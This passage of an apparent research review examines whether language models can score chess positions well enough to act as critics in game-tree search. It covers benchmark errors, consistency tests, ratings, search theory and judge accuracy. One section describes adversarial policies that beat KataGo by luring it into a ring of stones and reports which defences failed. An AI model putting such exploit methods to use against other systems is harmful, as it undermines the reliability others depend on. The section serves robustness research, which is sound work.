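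GPT-5 with reasoning, the best model overall, got 40 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It got 97 per cent on questions about the rules, such as listing the legal moves. The standard error with 500 questions is about 2 points, so GPT-5 was clearly better than chance. But the options were far enough apart that an evaluator whose error was always below 50 centipawns would have answered every question correctly, so GPT-5 was presumably off by at least that much in most positions. Choosing +200 when the answer was +400 was marked the same as choosing −400, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 favoured the wrong side.

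Wen and colleagues also read GPT-5's wrong answers from the whole benchmark. In some, it had misread the board, for example by confusing a knight's position or reasoning about a piece that did not exist. In others, it misjudged whether a move was legal, analysed a position soundly but then chose the wrong move, or concluded that a question had no answer when it had one. Adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt improved overall results considerably. A search program could easily include such a list in its critic's prompt.

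Reasoning also improved accuracy. GPT-5 answered 44.0 per cent of the whole benchmark correctly without it and 79.3 per cent with it, and models tested both ways gained 14.7 points on average. With reasoning, GPT-5's answers were about seven times as long, at 9,142 tokens per question, and a critic that reasoned this way would generate a similar number of tokens at every leaf.

### Scores in centipawns

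Hu and colleagues asked six models for a score instead of offering options. They gave each position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line code that lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side. They collected the answers in late November 2025 and compared them with scores from Stockfish 16.1 searching ten plies deep. The table gives the average size of the error in centipawns. The first column of figures averages results from five sets of 500 items each, and the other two columns come from single sets.

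| Model | All five sets | Ordinary early-game positions | Positions without pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 114 | 453 |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 112 | 620 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 130 | 686 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 189 | 729 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 200 | 970 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 533 | 1,340 |

Even the lowest overall average error, 330 centipawns, is about the value of a bishop. The problem is probably smaller than the averages suggest, because three of the five sets contain positions reached by random moves, which often leave one side so far ahead that an error of this size matters little. Hu and colleagues also asked the models for White's winning chances, but they report average errors only in centipawns.

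The early-game positions came from rated games on Lichess, after 8 to 20 plies. An error of 112 centipawns in a level position is worth about ten percentage points of winning chances on Lichess's scale. Many games are still fairly even at this stage, so an evaluator that always output zero might do nearly as well as the models. The paper doesn't report the error for that baseline or for a piece count, so its figures can't show whether the models capture anything about a position that a simple formula would miss.

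The averages also leave out every score above 10,000 centipawns, which the prompt reserved for forced mates. On the three sets built from random play, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave such a score in 578 of 2,376 numerical answers, although Stockfish had found no mate in any of these positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 422 of 2,695 and GPT-5.1 in only 10 of 2,822. Claude might lose its narrow lead in the table if false mates counted as errors.

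Some of the apparent false mates may be correct, however. In one position, Black is in check and has a single legal reply, after which Black threatens mate in several ways. Stockfish scored the position at −637 when it searched 12 plies deep, but found a forced mate for Black at 18. Two models had answered −30,000, which looked like a gross error when compared with the shallower search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 0, which is wrong compared with either search. The position belongs to another set of 500 positions, in which the side to move has only one legal move and is nearly always in check. Claude still had the lowest average error on that set, at 406 centipawns, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 1,423.

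A search mostly compares closely related positions, so Hu and colleagues also tested pairs of positions one move apart whose Stockfish scores differed by at least 80 centipawns. They compared the size of the change in each model's score with the size of the change in Stockfish's. GPT-5.1 came closest, but was still off by 298 centipawns on average. The measure ignores direction, so a model that scored a blunder as an improvement of the same size would have no error. The 298 figure is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the average size of Stockfish's changes.

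### Tests that need no answer key

Mirroring a chess position left to right doesn't change its value if neither side can castle. If an evaluator gives the two positions different scores, at least one score must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true value.

The size of the disagreement also sets a minimum for the error. If a and b are the scores for two positions that share the true value v, then

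|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|.

When two scores that should be equal are 300 centipawns apart, at least one is off by 150 or more. Software engineers call comparing outputs this way metamorphic testing, and they use it when correct answers are hard to get or unavailable. For a new game with no strong engine, it may be the only quick way to test an evaluator before using it in play.

Passing such a test is weak evidence of accuracy, because an evaluator that always answers zero would pass every time. In one of the paper's examples, Stockfish scored a position at −447, and at +425 after the two sides had swapped colours. DeepSeek Chat answered −150 and +150, which is consistent but roughly 300 centipawns too close to zero both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −450 for both positions, which was off by 3 centipawns for the first and 875 for the second. The prompt required the models to assess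 the position from the viewpoint of the side to move and then convert the score to White's, so Claude may have made a mistake in the conversion, but the answers contained no reasoning to check.

Hu and colleagues used four transformations that should leave a score unchanged or only reverse its sign:

- swapping the colours and turning the board to match;
- rotating a position without pawns by 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 moves to h8 (pawns would end up facing the wrong way);
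- mirroring the board from left to right;
- replacing the FEN code with sentences that list the same pieces and squares.

A pair counted as consistent if its two scores, after any change of sign, were within 300 centipawns of each other. Pairs with a refusal, a failed call or a claim of forced mate counted against the model. In a fifth test the models had to reject illegal positions, such as one with two white kings. The table gives the percentage of 500 items that each model handled correctly.

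| Model | Colour swap | Rotation | Mirror | Rewording | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0 | 2.8 | 73.2 | 97.4 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 3.2 | 65.2 | 94.4 | 79.2 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0 | 9.0 | 71.0 | 88.2 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4 | 1.6 | 76.0 | 93.0 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2 | 3.6 | 27.2 | 59.8 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0 | 10.6 | 42.8 | 54.2 | 55.6 |

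Every model did poorly on rotated positions. Almost half of the 3,000 answers for these positions contained no score, and nearly all of those described a legal position as illegal. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, when each side had exactly one. Only 355 answers for the unrotated positions lacked a score, so the unusual material can't be the whole explanation. FEN normally begins with Black's home row and ends with White's. Rotation puts White's king at the far end of the board, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the models rely on FEN's usual layout instead of working out where the pieces stand.

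This is the least worrying failure for a program that plays ordinary chess, because positions with no pawns and White's king on the eighth rank seldom arise. The colour-swap and mirror results matter more, and the best model failed each of those tests about a quarter of the time. The 300-centipawn threshold for failure is generous, since a difference that large is more than enough to turn a level game into a lost one.

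The rewording results look much better, but this set used the early-game positions, where most scores were probably close to zero and so would usually be within 300 centipawns of each other. The results don't show that the models would score two descriptions of a complicated middlegame as consistently.

Failing to reject illegal positions is also a less serious fault in search, because a search program generates only legal ones. When a position had a white pawn on g1, where no white pawn can stand, DeepSeek Chat scored it at +10,000 and GPT-5.1 at +250. These answers suggest that a model can produce a confident score without having checked the board. The opposite mistake, refusing to score a legal position, would leave part of the search tree without a score, and it happened in about 12 per cent of the unrotated positions without pawns.

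With rotation left out, the six models ranked in the same order by average inconsistency as by accuracy, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 swapped places. Six models are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern held, a developer without a reference engine could use consistency tests to choose between critics.

### How far to trust these results

Five of the six models answered without reasoning first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did reason, came fifth in accuracy, but it reached its token limit without answering in 144 of its 6,000 queries, and it differs from the others in many ways besides reasoning. A fair comparison would run the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved results in *ChessQA*, which suggests that the other five models could do better with it, though each leaf would take more computation.

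The choice of positions also made the tests harder. Hu and colleagues used random moves for the colour-swap, mirror and rotation sets so that the models could not have memorised the positions. A critic in a real search would score positions closer to its training data, at least along the more reasonable lines. Many of the original mirror and rotation positions included castling rights, which the transformed versions lost. The researchers kept a pair only if Stockfish scored the two positions within 80 centipawns of each other, so the lost rights can't explain gaps of 300 centipawns. Each model scored each position only once, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the transformation from ordinary variation between answers.

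Chess engines fail some of these tests too. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr ran four consistency checks on Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, and both engines violated all four. Also in 2023, Manuel Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation they tried. But when Axel Martin and colleagues repeated the work in 2025 with deeper searches and positions from real games, Stockfish was much more consistent. They report that every position has a depth beyond which the differences disappear. An engine's inconsistency thus comes largely from stopping the search early, and more computing time removes it. There is no comparable evidence yet that more reasoning makes a language model more consistent.

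### Newer models on the quality of a move

The models in these two studies are now at least a year old. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones by giving each a position and a move and asking it to explain the move as a chess instructor would. A second model split the commentary into separate claims and checked them with chess software. Without access to such software, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10.0 per cent of the checkable claims wrong, GPT-5.4 got 22.0 per cent wrong, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 55.5 per cent wrong.

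One comment praised a queen move to e4 because it centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter Black's position along the e-file. The move did centralise the queen, but it did not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. An evaluator that made the same mistakes would credit White with two threats that did not exist.

Hebbar and colleagues also compared each commentary's verdict on the move with an engine's, using only moves that were clearly good or clearly bad. Of the 265 moves, 224 were sound, so a commentator who never criticised a move would be right 84.5 per cent of the time. They therefore measured how well the models picked out the bad moves, and concluded that models without an engine could not do so reliably. Picking out bad moves is close to what a search needs, because calling a move a mistake means judging that it leads to a worse position than another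 move would. But a model asked to explain a move may look for its merits, and might be more critical if asked only who is winning.

Giving GPT-5.4 chess tools, including Stockfish, reduced its share of false claims to 9.2 per cent. That is useful for teaching, but a program that can call Stockfish doesn't need a language model to score positions.

### Playing strength in late 2026

The best general models have become strong players. The hobby leaderboard chessbenchllm matches them against each other and against engines of known strength, and estimates their ratings on Lichess's scale for slow games. These are some of its figures from November 2026. "High" and "medium" refer to the amount of reasoning.

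| Player | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 1430 | 1277–1582 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 487 | 373–600 | 59 |
| Random mover | 400 (fixed) | – | 2,003 |
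| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 107 | 19–196 | 201 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82–95 | 204 |

By the site's estimate, a Lichess rating of 2243 corresponds to roughly 2130 on the international chess federation's scale, the level of a strong club player. The margins of error are wide, and the order of the top few models could easily change. The gap between GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning is far too large to be chance, and it is the best reason to think that Hu and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.1 without reasoning, measured performance well short of what current models can do.

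The official figures are older. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on the data-science site Kaggle in which each pair of models played 40 games. Among the models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash with 1297, o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The scale sets the weakest model to zero, so these numbers can't be compared with Lichess ratings, but the hobby leaderboard ranks these five models in the same order when each uses its best setting.

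Ratings from different tests can still differ widely. Bhaskar and colleagues, who also anchored their results to Lichess's scale, rated their chess model Queen at 2697, more than 600 points above GPT-5.6-Sol and more than 450 above Gemini-3.1-Pro. That puts GPT-5.6-Sol a little below 2100, whereas chessbenchllm rates it at 1587. The two sources roughly agree on Gemini-3.1-Pro.

Newer models are not always stronger players, either. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is rated about 500 on the hobby leaderboard even at its highest reasoning setting, far below the older GPT-5.1. A developer who replaced a critic's model with its successor would therefore have to test the critic again.

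### Why a good player can be a poor evaluator, and the reverse

GPT-4, which Guo and colleagues used as their critic, is rated on chessbenchllm well below a player that picks its moves at random. That rating can't be a fair measure of its chess judgement, because it also reflects games lost through illegal moves. A model that suggests an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. GPT-4's first suggestion was legal 86.9 per cent of the time. If its second try were illegal as often as its first, GPT-4 would forfeit on about 1.7 per cent of its turns and lose about half of all 40-move games that way, while a random player that chooses only among legal moves would never forfeit.

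*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves. Only models trained to reason scored above 50 per cent. The others lost 72 per cent of their games on average by failing to follow the instructions, and under 3 per cent by being checkmated. Against a chess engine, the strongest model tested, o3 with a low reasoning setting, reached a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale.

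A model used only to evaluate positions never has to name a legal move, so failing to do so would not affect its use as a critic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average error in the tests by Hu and colleagues, but without reasoning it is rated 380 points below GPT-5.1 and almost 300 below a player that moves at random.

A model can also choose moves well while scoring positions badly. In the small example tree, White's three moves are worth +40, +30 and −200 centipawns. A model that scored them +340, +330 and +100 would be wrong by 300 every time but would still choose the best move. One that scored them +20, +45 and −190 would be wrong by only 15 on average but would choose the second best. Playing strength depends on ranking the moves within a position correctly, whereas average error also includes shifts that affect every move equally and so don't change the ranking.

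Language models may find some good moves without judging positions. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that does not reason before answering, is rated above most of the reasoning models from 2025. It was built to continue text, and chessbenchllm shows the models the moves played so far, so it may be predicting the next move in the record of a good game. That skill produces a plausible move but not a score for the position, so it would be more useful in a pruner than in a critic.

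An average score can also hide serious mistakes, because one bad score in 40 barely changes it, while a single blunder can lose an otherwise good 40-move game. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, blundered on 31.3 per cent of its moves, and o4-mini with medium reasoning blundered on 4.2 per cent. Even at the lower rate, a player would make one or two blunders in a 40-move game.

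### Whether models act on the lines they write down

A reasoning model often writes out possible continuations before it answers, which resembles a small search. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, notes that piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety appear in the "thoughts" of Google's leading models. If this analysis determines the answer, a reasoning model used as the evaluator would benefit from looking ahead even at a leaf of the search tree.

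Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, measured how far ahead language models look in four-in-a-row, played on a 4-by-9 board where a piece can go on any empty square. They chose this game partly because training data probably contains much less about it than about chess. Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, GPT-5 turned each written analysis into a tree of the moves it mentioned. On average the models looked 1.8 plies ahead at most, compared with an earlier estimate of 4 to 6 for people playing the same game.

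The researchers then tried to predict each move from its tree. They scored positions with a formula h, which counts patterns such as three pieces in a row, and combined the scores by the rule

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·(best V among the next positions in the tree),

where "best" means best for the side to move. With γ at 1 this is ordinary minimax, and with γ at 0 it ignores everything after the model's own move. Suppose one move makes three in a row and scores 5, but the analysis notes a reply that reduces this to −10. Another move scores 2, and 1 after the best reply. Minimax picks the second move. With γ at 0, the rule picks the first.

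The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. When the two extreme versions predicted different moves, only the version that ignored the deeper lines was right on 1,236 turns, and only minimax was right on 512. In the earlier research on people, minimax predicted the moves better.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from three models' analyses and had each model choose a move again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32 to 60 per cent of turns, depending on the model. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences reduced this rate to 2.5 to 4.5 per cent. Restoring the deeper lines as well made almost no further difference.

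The first result depends on h being a fair substitute for the model's own judgement, since minimax would predict badly if h misjudged the deeper positions. This matters less for the second result, but a restored paragraph may already contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead. The models were also open ones playing an unfamiliar game, and the strongest chess players in the table above may behave differently. More reasoning did improve play. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking deeper made no measurable difference after accounting for the number of candidates.

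Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring the deeper lines may even be sensible. A model has to work out each new board, and if its version of the board gets less reliable with every move, a conclusion drawn three moves later deserves little weight. A search program avoids this problem because it stores the exact board at every step.

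## What search does with an evaluator's mistakes

A program with a perfect evaluator needs to look only one ply ahead. With an imperfect one, searching a larger tree usually leads to better moves, but this is not guaranteed, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains. Language models' scores are far from perfect, so the second question is whether looking ahead corrects their errors or leads the program towards wrongly scored positions.

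Chess engines provide good evidence that search can correct an evaluator's mistakes. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas, 2024) adds one move of lookahead to existing engines. For each legal move, one engine picks the opponent's reply and another scores the resulting position, and the program plays the move with the best score. This program beat the engine that supplied its scores, by very large margins in fast games and smaller ones in slow games. However, in a position with 30 legal moves, it did about 60 times as much computation as a single engine evaluation.

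The theory behind the method guarantees this improvement only if the evaluator already plays close to perfectly. A poor prediction of the opponent's reply can also make a catastrophic move look good, as with PokéChamp.

### A bound on the error

*Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, which describes the chess program with GPT-4 as pruner and critic, also contains a proof about how far the search's estimate of the current position can be from the true value. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the error is at most

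γ^H · ε₀ + ε₁ / (1 − γ) + K / √N.

γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. H is the search depth, where one step is a move by each side. K is the number of moves the pruner keeps in each position, and N is the number of simulations.

The first term is the critic's contribution, where ε₀ is the largest gap between the critic's score and the true value in any position. Backup can't enlarge this gap. If every score is off by at most 50 centipawns, the highest score is within 50 of the highest true value, and the lowest score is within 50 of the lowest. The discount then shrinks the gap at each step. At depth 10, 90 per cent of the critic's error remains with a discount of 0.99, and 35 per cent with a discount of 0.9.

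Chess has no natural discount, since a win on move 80 counts as much as a win on move 20. With γ at 1, the critic's error no longer shrinks with depth and the second term requires dividing by zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. A programmer could add a discount, but that changes the game by making later wins worth less. With γ at 0.9, a forced win 40 moves away is worth only 0.015 times as much as an immediate one, and a small error in the critic's estimate would make it look like a draw.

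The other difficulty is that ε₀ depends only on the position with the largest error. On a scale from −1 to 1, a critic that scores one lost position as a certain win has an ε₀ of 2, the largest possible error. Hu and colleagues measured average errors of a few hundred centipawns for language models, but these averages can't be used as ε₀, which may be many times larger.

The second term covers the pruner's mistakes. ε₁ is the most value a player can lose in one position because the pruner left out the best move. Dividing it by 1 − γ allows for the same loss at every turn, which multiplies it by 10 with a discount of 0.9 and by 100 with a discount of 0.99. Searching deeper doesn't reduce this term. A pruner's mistakes can therefore raise the bound much more than a critic's, although in practice a pruner is unlikely to make its worst mistake at every move.

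The third term is the sampling error, which halves when the number of simulations quadruples. With 50 simulations, K / √N is 0.71 if the pruner keeps five moves and 4.2 if the search considers all 30. Without a pruner, the search would need 1,800 simulations to reach 0.71. The hidden constants make the individual figures meaningless, but their ratio shows why pruning helps a small search so much.

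The bound applies to the value of the current position and doesn't directly measure how good the chosen move is. If the program's estimate for each move is within 50 centipawns of the truth, the move it picks can be up to 100 centipawns worse than the best move, because it may overrate the move it picks by 50 and underrate the best move by 50.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A worst-case bound treats all errors alike, but their effect on a search depends on how they are distributed among the positions it compares.

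Random errors vary unpredictably from one position to the next. Averaging over many leaves shrinks them, but Monte Carlo tree search benefits only if it keeps visiting the positions concerned, and an unlucky first score can stop it from collecting the later scores that would have corrected the error. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) used scores from a trained version of the language model Llama-3-8B in a tree search for mathematics problems. The scores were so unstable on hard problems that the search could get stuck in one branch and leave better ones unexplored.

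An error shared by all the moves being compared doesn't change their ranking unless the search reaches the end of a game, where the program knows the exact result. Suppose an evaluator overrates White by 100 centipawns everywhere, and White can either force a draw, which scores 0, or play on in a slightly worse position, at −50. The evaluator scores that position at +50, so White turns down the draw.

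An error in favour of the side to move affects all the leaves of a fixed-depth search equally, because the same side is to move at each of them. But Monte Carlo tree search scores leaves at different depths, so the error favours White at some leaves and Black at others.

Systematic errors that favour certain moves do the most damage. Suppose a critic overrates attacks on the king by 100 centipawns. In the small example tree, White should play A, worth +40, rather than B, worth +30. If Black's first reply to B leaves White with an attack, the critic scores that leaf at +130 instead of +30. The lowest score under B becomes +90, so White wrongly plays B. Averaging over more positions with the same kind of attack would not help.

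A deeper search can correct such an error if it reaches the point where the attack fails. This seems to be why Stockfish's scores for equivalent positions converge as it searches deeper. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Stockfish played worse with its old hand-written formula than with its neural network, but its evaluations were more consistent. The formula version may have been more consistent because it searched more positions, which corrected some of the evaluator's inconsistencies. A language-model critic is too slow for a program to correct many errors this way.

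### Why the best-looking move is overrated

Even purely random errors bias the result when a program picks the move with the highest score. Suppose White has 30 equally good moves and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200 centipawns. On average, the highest-scoring move will be overrated by 2.04 standard deviations, or about 408 centipawns. This bias grows as the program compares more moves.

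| Equally good moves compared | Average overrating of the top-scoring move, in centipawns |
|---|---|
| 2 | 113 |
| 5 | 233 |
| 10 | 308 |
| 30 | 408 |
| 100 | 502 |
| 1,000 | 648 |

A standard deviation of 200 corresponds to an average error of about 160, which is between GPT-5.1's average error on early-game positions and its average error across all of Hu and colleagues' test sets. Coulom's best-score backup overestimated the value of Go positions for the same reason.

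If the moves really are equally good, picking an overrated one does no harm. But suppose one move is 200 centipawns better than the other 29. The critic would give it the highest score only about 18 per cent of the time. If a pruner first cut the list to five moves including the best one, that figure would rise to about 49 per cent. A pruner can make a noisy critic more useful, as long as the pruner doesn't discard the best move.

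At the opponent's turn the effect reverses, because minimax takes the lowest score. If Black has 30 equally good replies, the lowest score is about 408 centipawns too low from White's point of view. When every White move allows 30 such replies, the moves are all underrated by similar amounts, which does little harm. The lowest of 30 scores also varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of about 100 centipawns instead of 200, so in this case looking one ply further makes the comparison between White's moves more reliable.

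The error is no longer the same for every move if White's moves leave Black with different numbers of good replies. A move that allows only two is underrated by 113 centipawns on average, compared with 408 for a move that allows 30. The program would then favour the more forcing move by almost three pawns because of evaluation error alone. In real positions the difference is smaller because most replies are plainly bad.

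The calculation also assumes independent errors, but positions one move apart look much alike, and a critic may misjudge them in similar ways. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the part that affects the ranking has half the standard deviation, and the overrating among 30 moves falls from 408 to 204 centipawns.

### When looking deeper makes play worse

In some games, searching deeper with an imperfect evaluator leads to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024), Beal, Nau and Pearl discovered and analysed it in the early 1980s. The three studied artificial board-splitting games, in which each final position is a win or a loss independently of the one next to it.

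Errors can grow as search passes evaluations up the tree in such a game. In a simple example, every position has two moves, and the side to move wins if at least one of them leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. 61.8 per cent of positions are wins for the side to move, the proportion that stays the same at every level. If an evaluator is wrong about the winner in 10 per cent of leaf positions, minimax is wrong about 11.7 per cent of positions one ply higher, 14.1 per cent after two plies and 16.0 per cent after three. The errors accumulate because a position is lost only if every move fails, so misjudging one move is enough to make a lost position look won.

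According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, Nau and colleagues traced the pathology in 2010 to three conditions: many moves per position, little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions, and an evaluator that uses few distinct scores. Most real games don't show the pathology because neighbouring positions have similar values. A side that is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead a few moves later, so several leaves support the same conclusion. Nau and colleagues did find the pathology in parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, the stone-sowing game.

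Exact results within the tree also help. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) tested a game-playing program with two evaluators. Deeper search made play worse when the evaluator recognised wins only at the lowest level of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various levels. In chess, checkmate can occur at almost any depth, and the program recognises it from the rules without using the evaluator.

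Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that the pathology can also occur in Monte Carlo tree search. In their artificial games, a player in a winning position always has at least one winning move. Each other move loses with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. This rate ranges from 0, where every move keeps the win, to 1, where only one does.

The averaging step explains part of the problem. Suppose the critical rate is 1 and every position has two moves. White's good move leads to a won position and the bad move to a lost one. One ply later, White is winning in 100 per cent of the positions after the good move and 50 per cent of those after the bad move. Over the next two plies, these shares become 50 and 25 per cent, then 75 and 62.5 per cent. The gap halves with each ply, so an average over a deep, evenly explored tree hardly distinguishes the two moves, even if the evaluator is perfect.

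Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that the pathology occurs at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is large enough. For a search with 100 simulations, the proof requires a constant of about 330, whereas values around 1 are common. Their experiments are more relevant to practice. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, drew the evaluator's scores from Stockfish's scores for winning and losing positions, and ran up to 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, it almost never happened. Minimax showed the same pathology, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

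They also estimated critical rates in chess, using deep Stockfish searches to decide who was winning. The rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 per cent of the sampled positions. This may be less alarming than it seems, because the method ignores draws and uses only the sign of the score, so a change from +5 to −5 centipawns counts as a change of winner. The rates also vary within a chess game, while the artificial games keep them constant. Schultz and colleagues' trained chess model kept improving with more search.

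These results still matter for a language-model critic. A critic that answers only "winning", "equal" or "losing" uses very few distinct scores, which is one of the conditions Nau and colleagues associated with the pathology. But a finer scale may not be enough to prevent it, because Nguyen and Ramanujan saw the pathology with finely graded scores. They recommend measuring how well a program plays with several amounts of search before relying on it. If the critic is expensive, this test could also show that the extra calls are not worth paying for.

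### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that reliably beats KataGo after training against a fixed copy of it. This attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. The same attacker loses to human amateurs.

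Search alone doesn't solve the problem. The attack can succeed even when KataGo visits ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add positions with rings to the training games. The second was to run nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. Each defence made some attacks harder, but newly trained attackers could still win.

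| Defence | Attack | Positions visited per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
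| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The two rows for the separately trained attacker show that search can correct an evaluator's mistakes. When the search visited eight times as many positions, the attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent. Other attacks still worked against much larger searches. In those cases the network probably makes the same mistake about the ring in nearly every position the search examines, so the search has few correct evaluations to pass back up the tree.

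The defended programs also learned specific examples better than the general idea. The program from the final round of training nearly always beat the earlier attackers but lost to new ones that used a ring of a slightly different shape. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is partly responsible, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn to judge such groups.

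Language models may have different weaknesses from the Go programs, since they learn mainly from text instead of from games against themselves. But the Go results show that an evaluator can perform very well on average and still make large errors in a particular kind of position, and that adding examples to the training data may not remove them. Search makes such a weakness more likely to matter, because the program looks for positions that the evaluator scores highly for the program's side.

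The comparison has limits. Finding the attacks on KataGo took a lot of computation, up to 1,401 days on a single graphics processor for one attacker in Tseng and colleagues' study. Ordinary opponents don't search for such attacks, and KataGo still beats almost all of them. A language-model critic's ordinary errors are a more immediate concern than deliberate attacks, because they are large enough to lose games even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

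### How accurate a judge has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, studied how accurate a judge must be for tree search to be worthwhile. One language model wrote candidate SQL database queries, or short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems, and a judge scored them. The researchers compared tree search with re-ranking, which generates several complete answers and picks the one with the highest score.

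One study first simulated judges of different quality by taking the correct score and reversing it at random. With a judge that was right at most 80 per cent of the time, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90 per cent, tree search improved sharply and began to overtake re-ranking, but it took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

Real language models mostly fell short of that standard. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher in 76 per cent of the SQL pairs and 94 per cent of the mathematics pairs. Checking whether a program ran and showing the judge its output helped weaker judges greatly. On one set of SQL questions, this raised a specially trained judge's accuracy from 69.7 to 88.5 per cent. Tree search with the improved judge still answered fewer questions correctly than re-ranking did, 67.5 per cent compared with 70.3. With a perfect judge,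 tree search answered 76.2 per cent correctly and re-ranking 71.0 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also examined the problems that re-ranking solved and tree search didn't. In at least half of them, the judge had scored a wrong program higher than a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search kept extending it and explored little else. The simulated judges made errors at random, but a real judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs, so 90 per cent accuracy may not be enough in practice.

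The 90 per cent figure can't be applied directly to chess either, because accuracy depends on how different the two moves are. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the chance of ranking two moves correctly when their true values differ by d is

Φ( d / (σ√2) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With a σ of 200 centipawns, a critic ranks two moves that differ by a pawn correctly 64 per cent of the time. It reaches 90 per cent only when they differ by about 360. To be right 90 per cent of the time about a difference of half a pawn, its errors would need a standard deviation of about 28.

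Later work has found the same problem with newer methods. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step and discards the rest, with writing many solutions independently. It counts a problem as solved if any final solution is correct. On the hardest competition problems, with one kind of judge, beam search was 7 percentage points ahead when each method produced a single solution, but 24 points behind when each produced 32. The deficit grew to 33 points when the judge had not been trained on problems of that difficulty.

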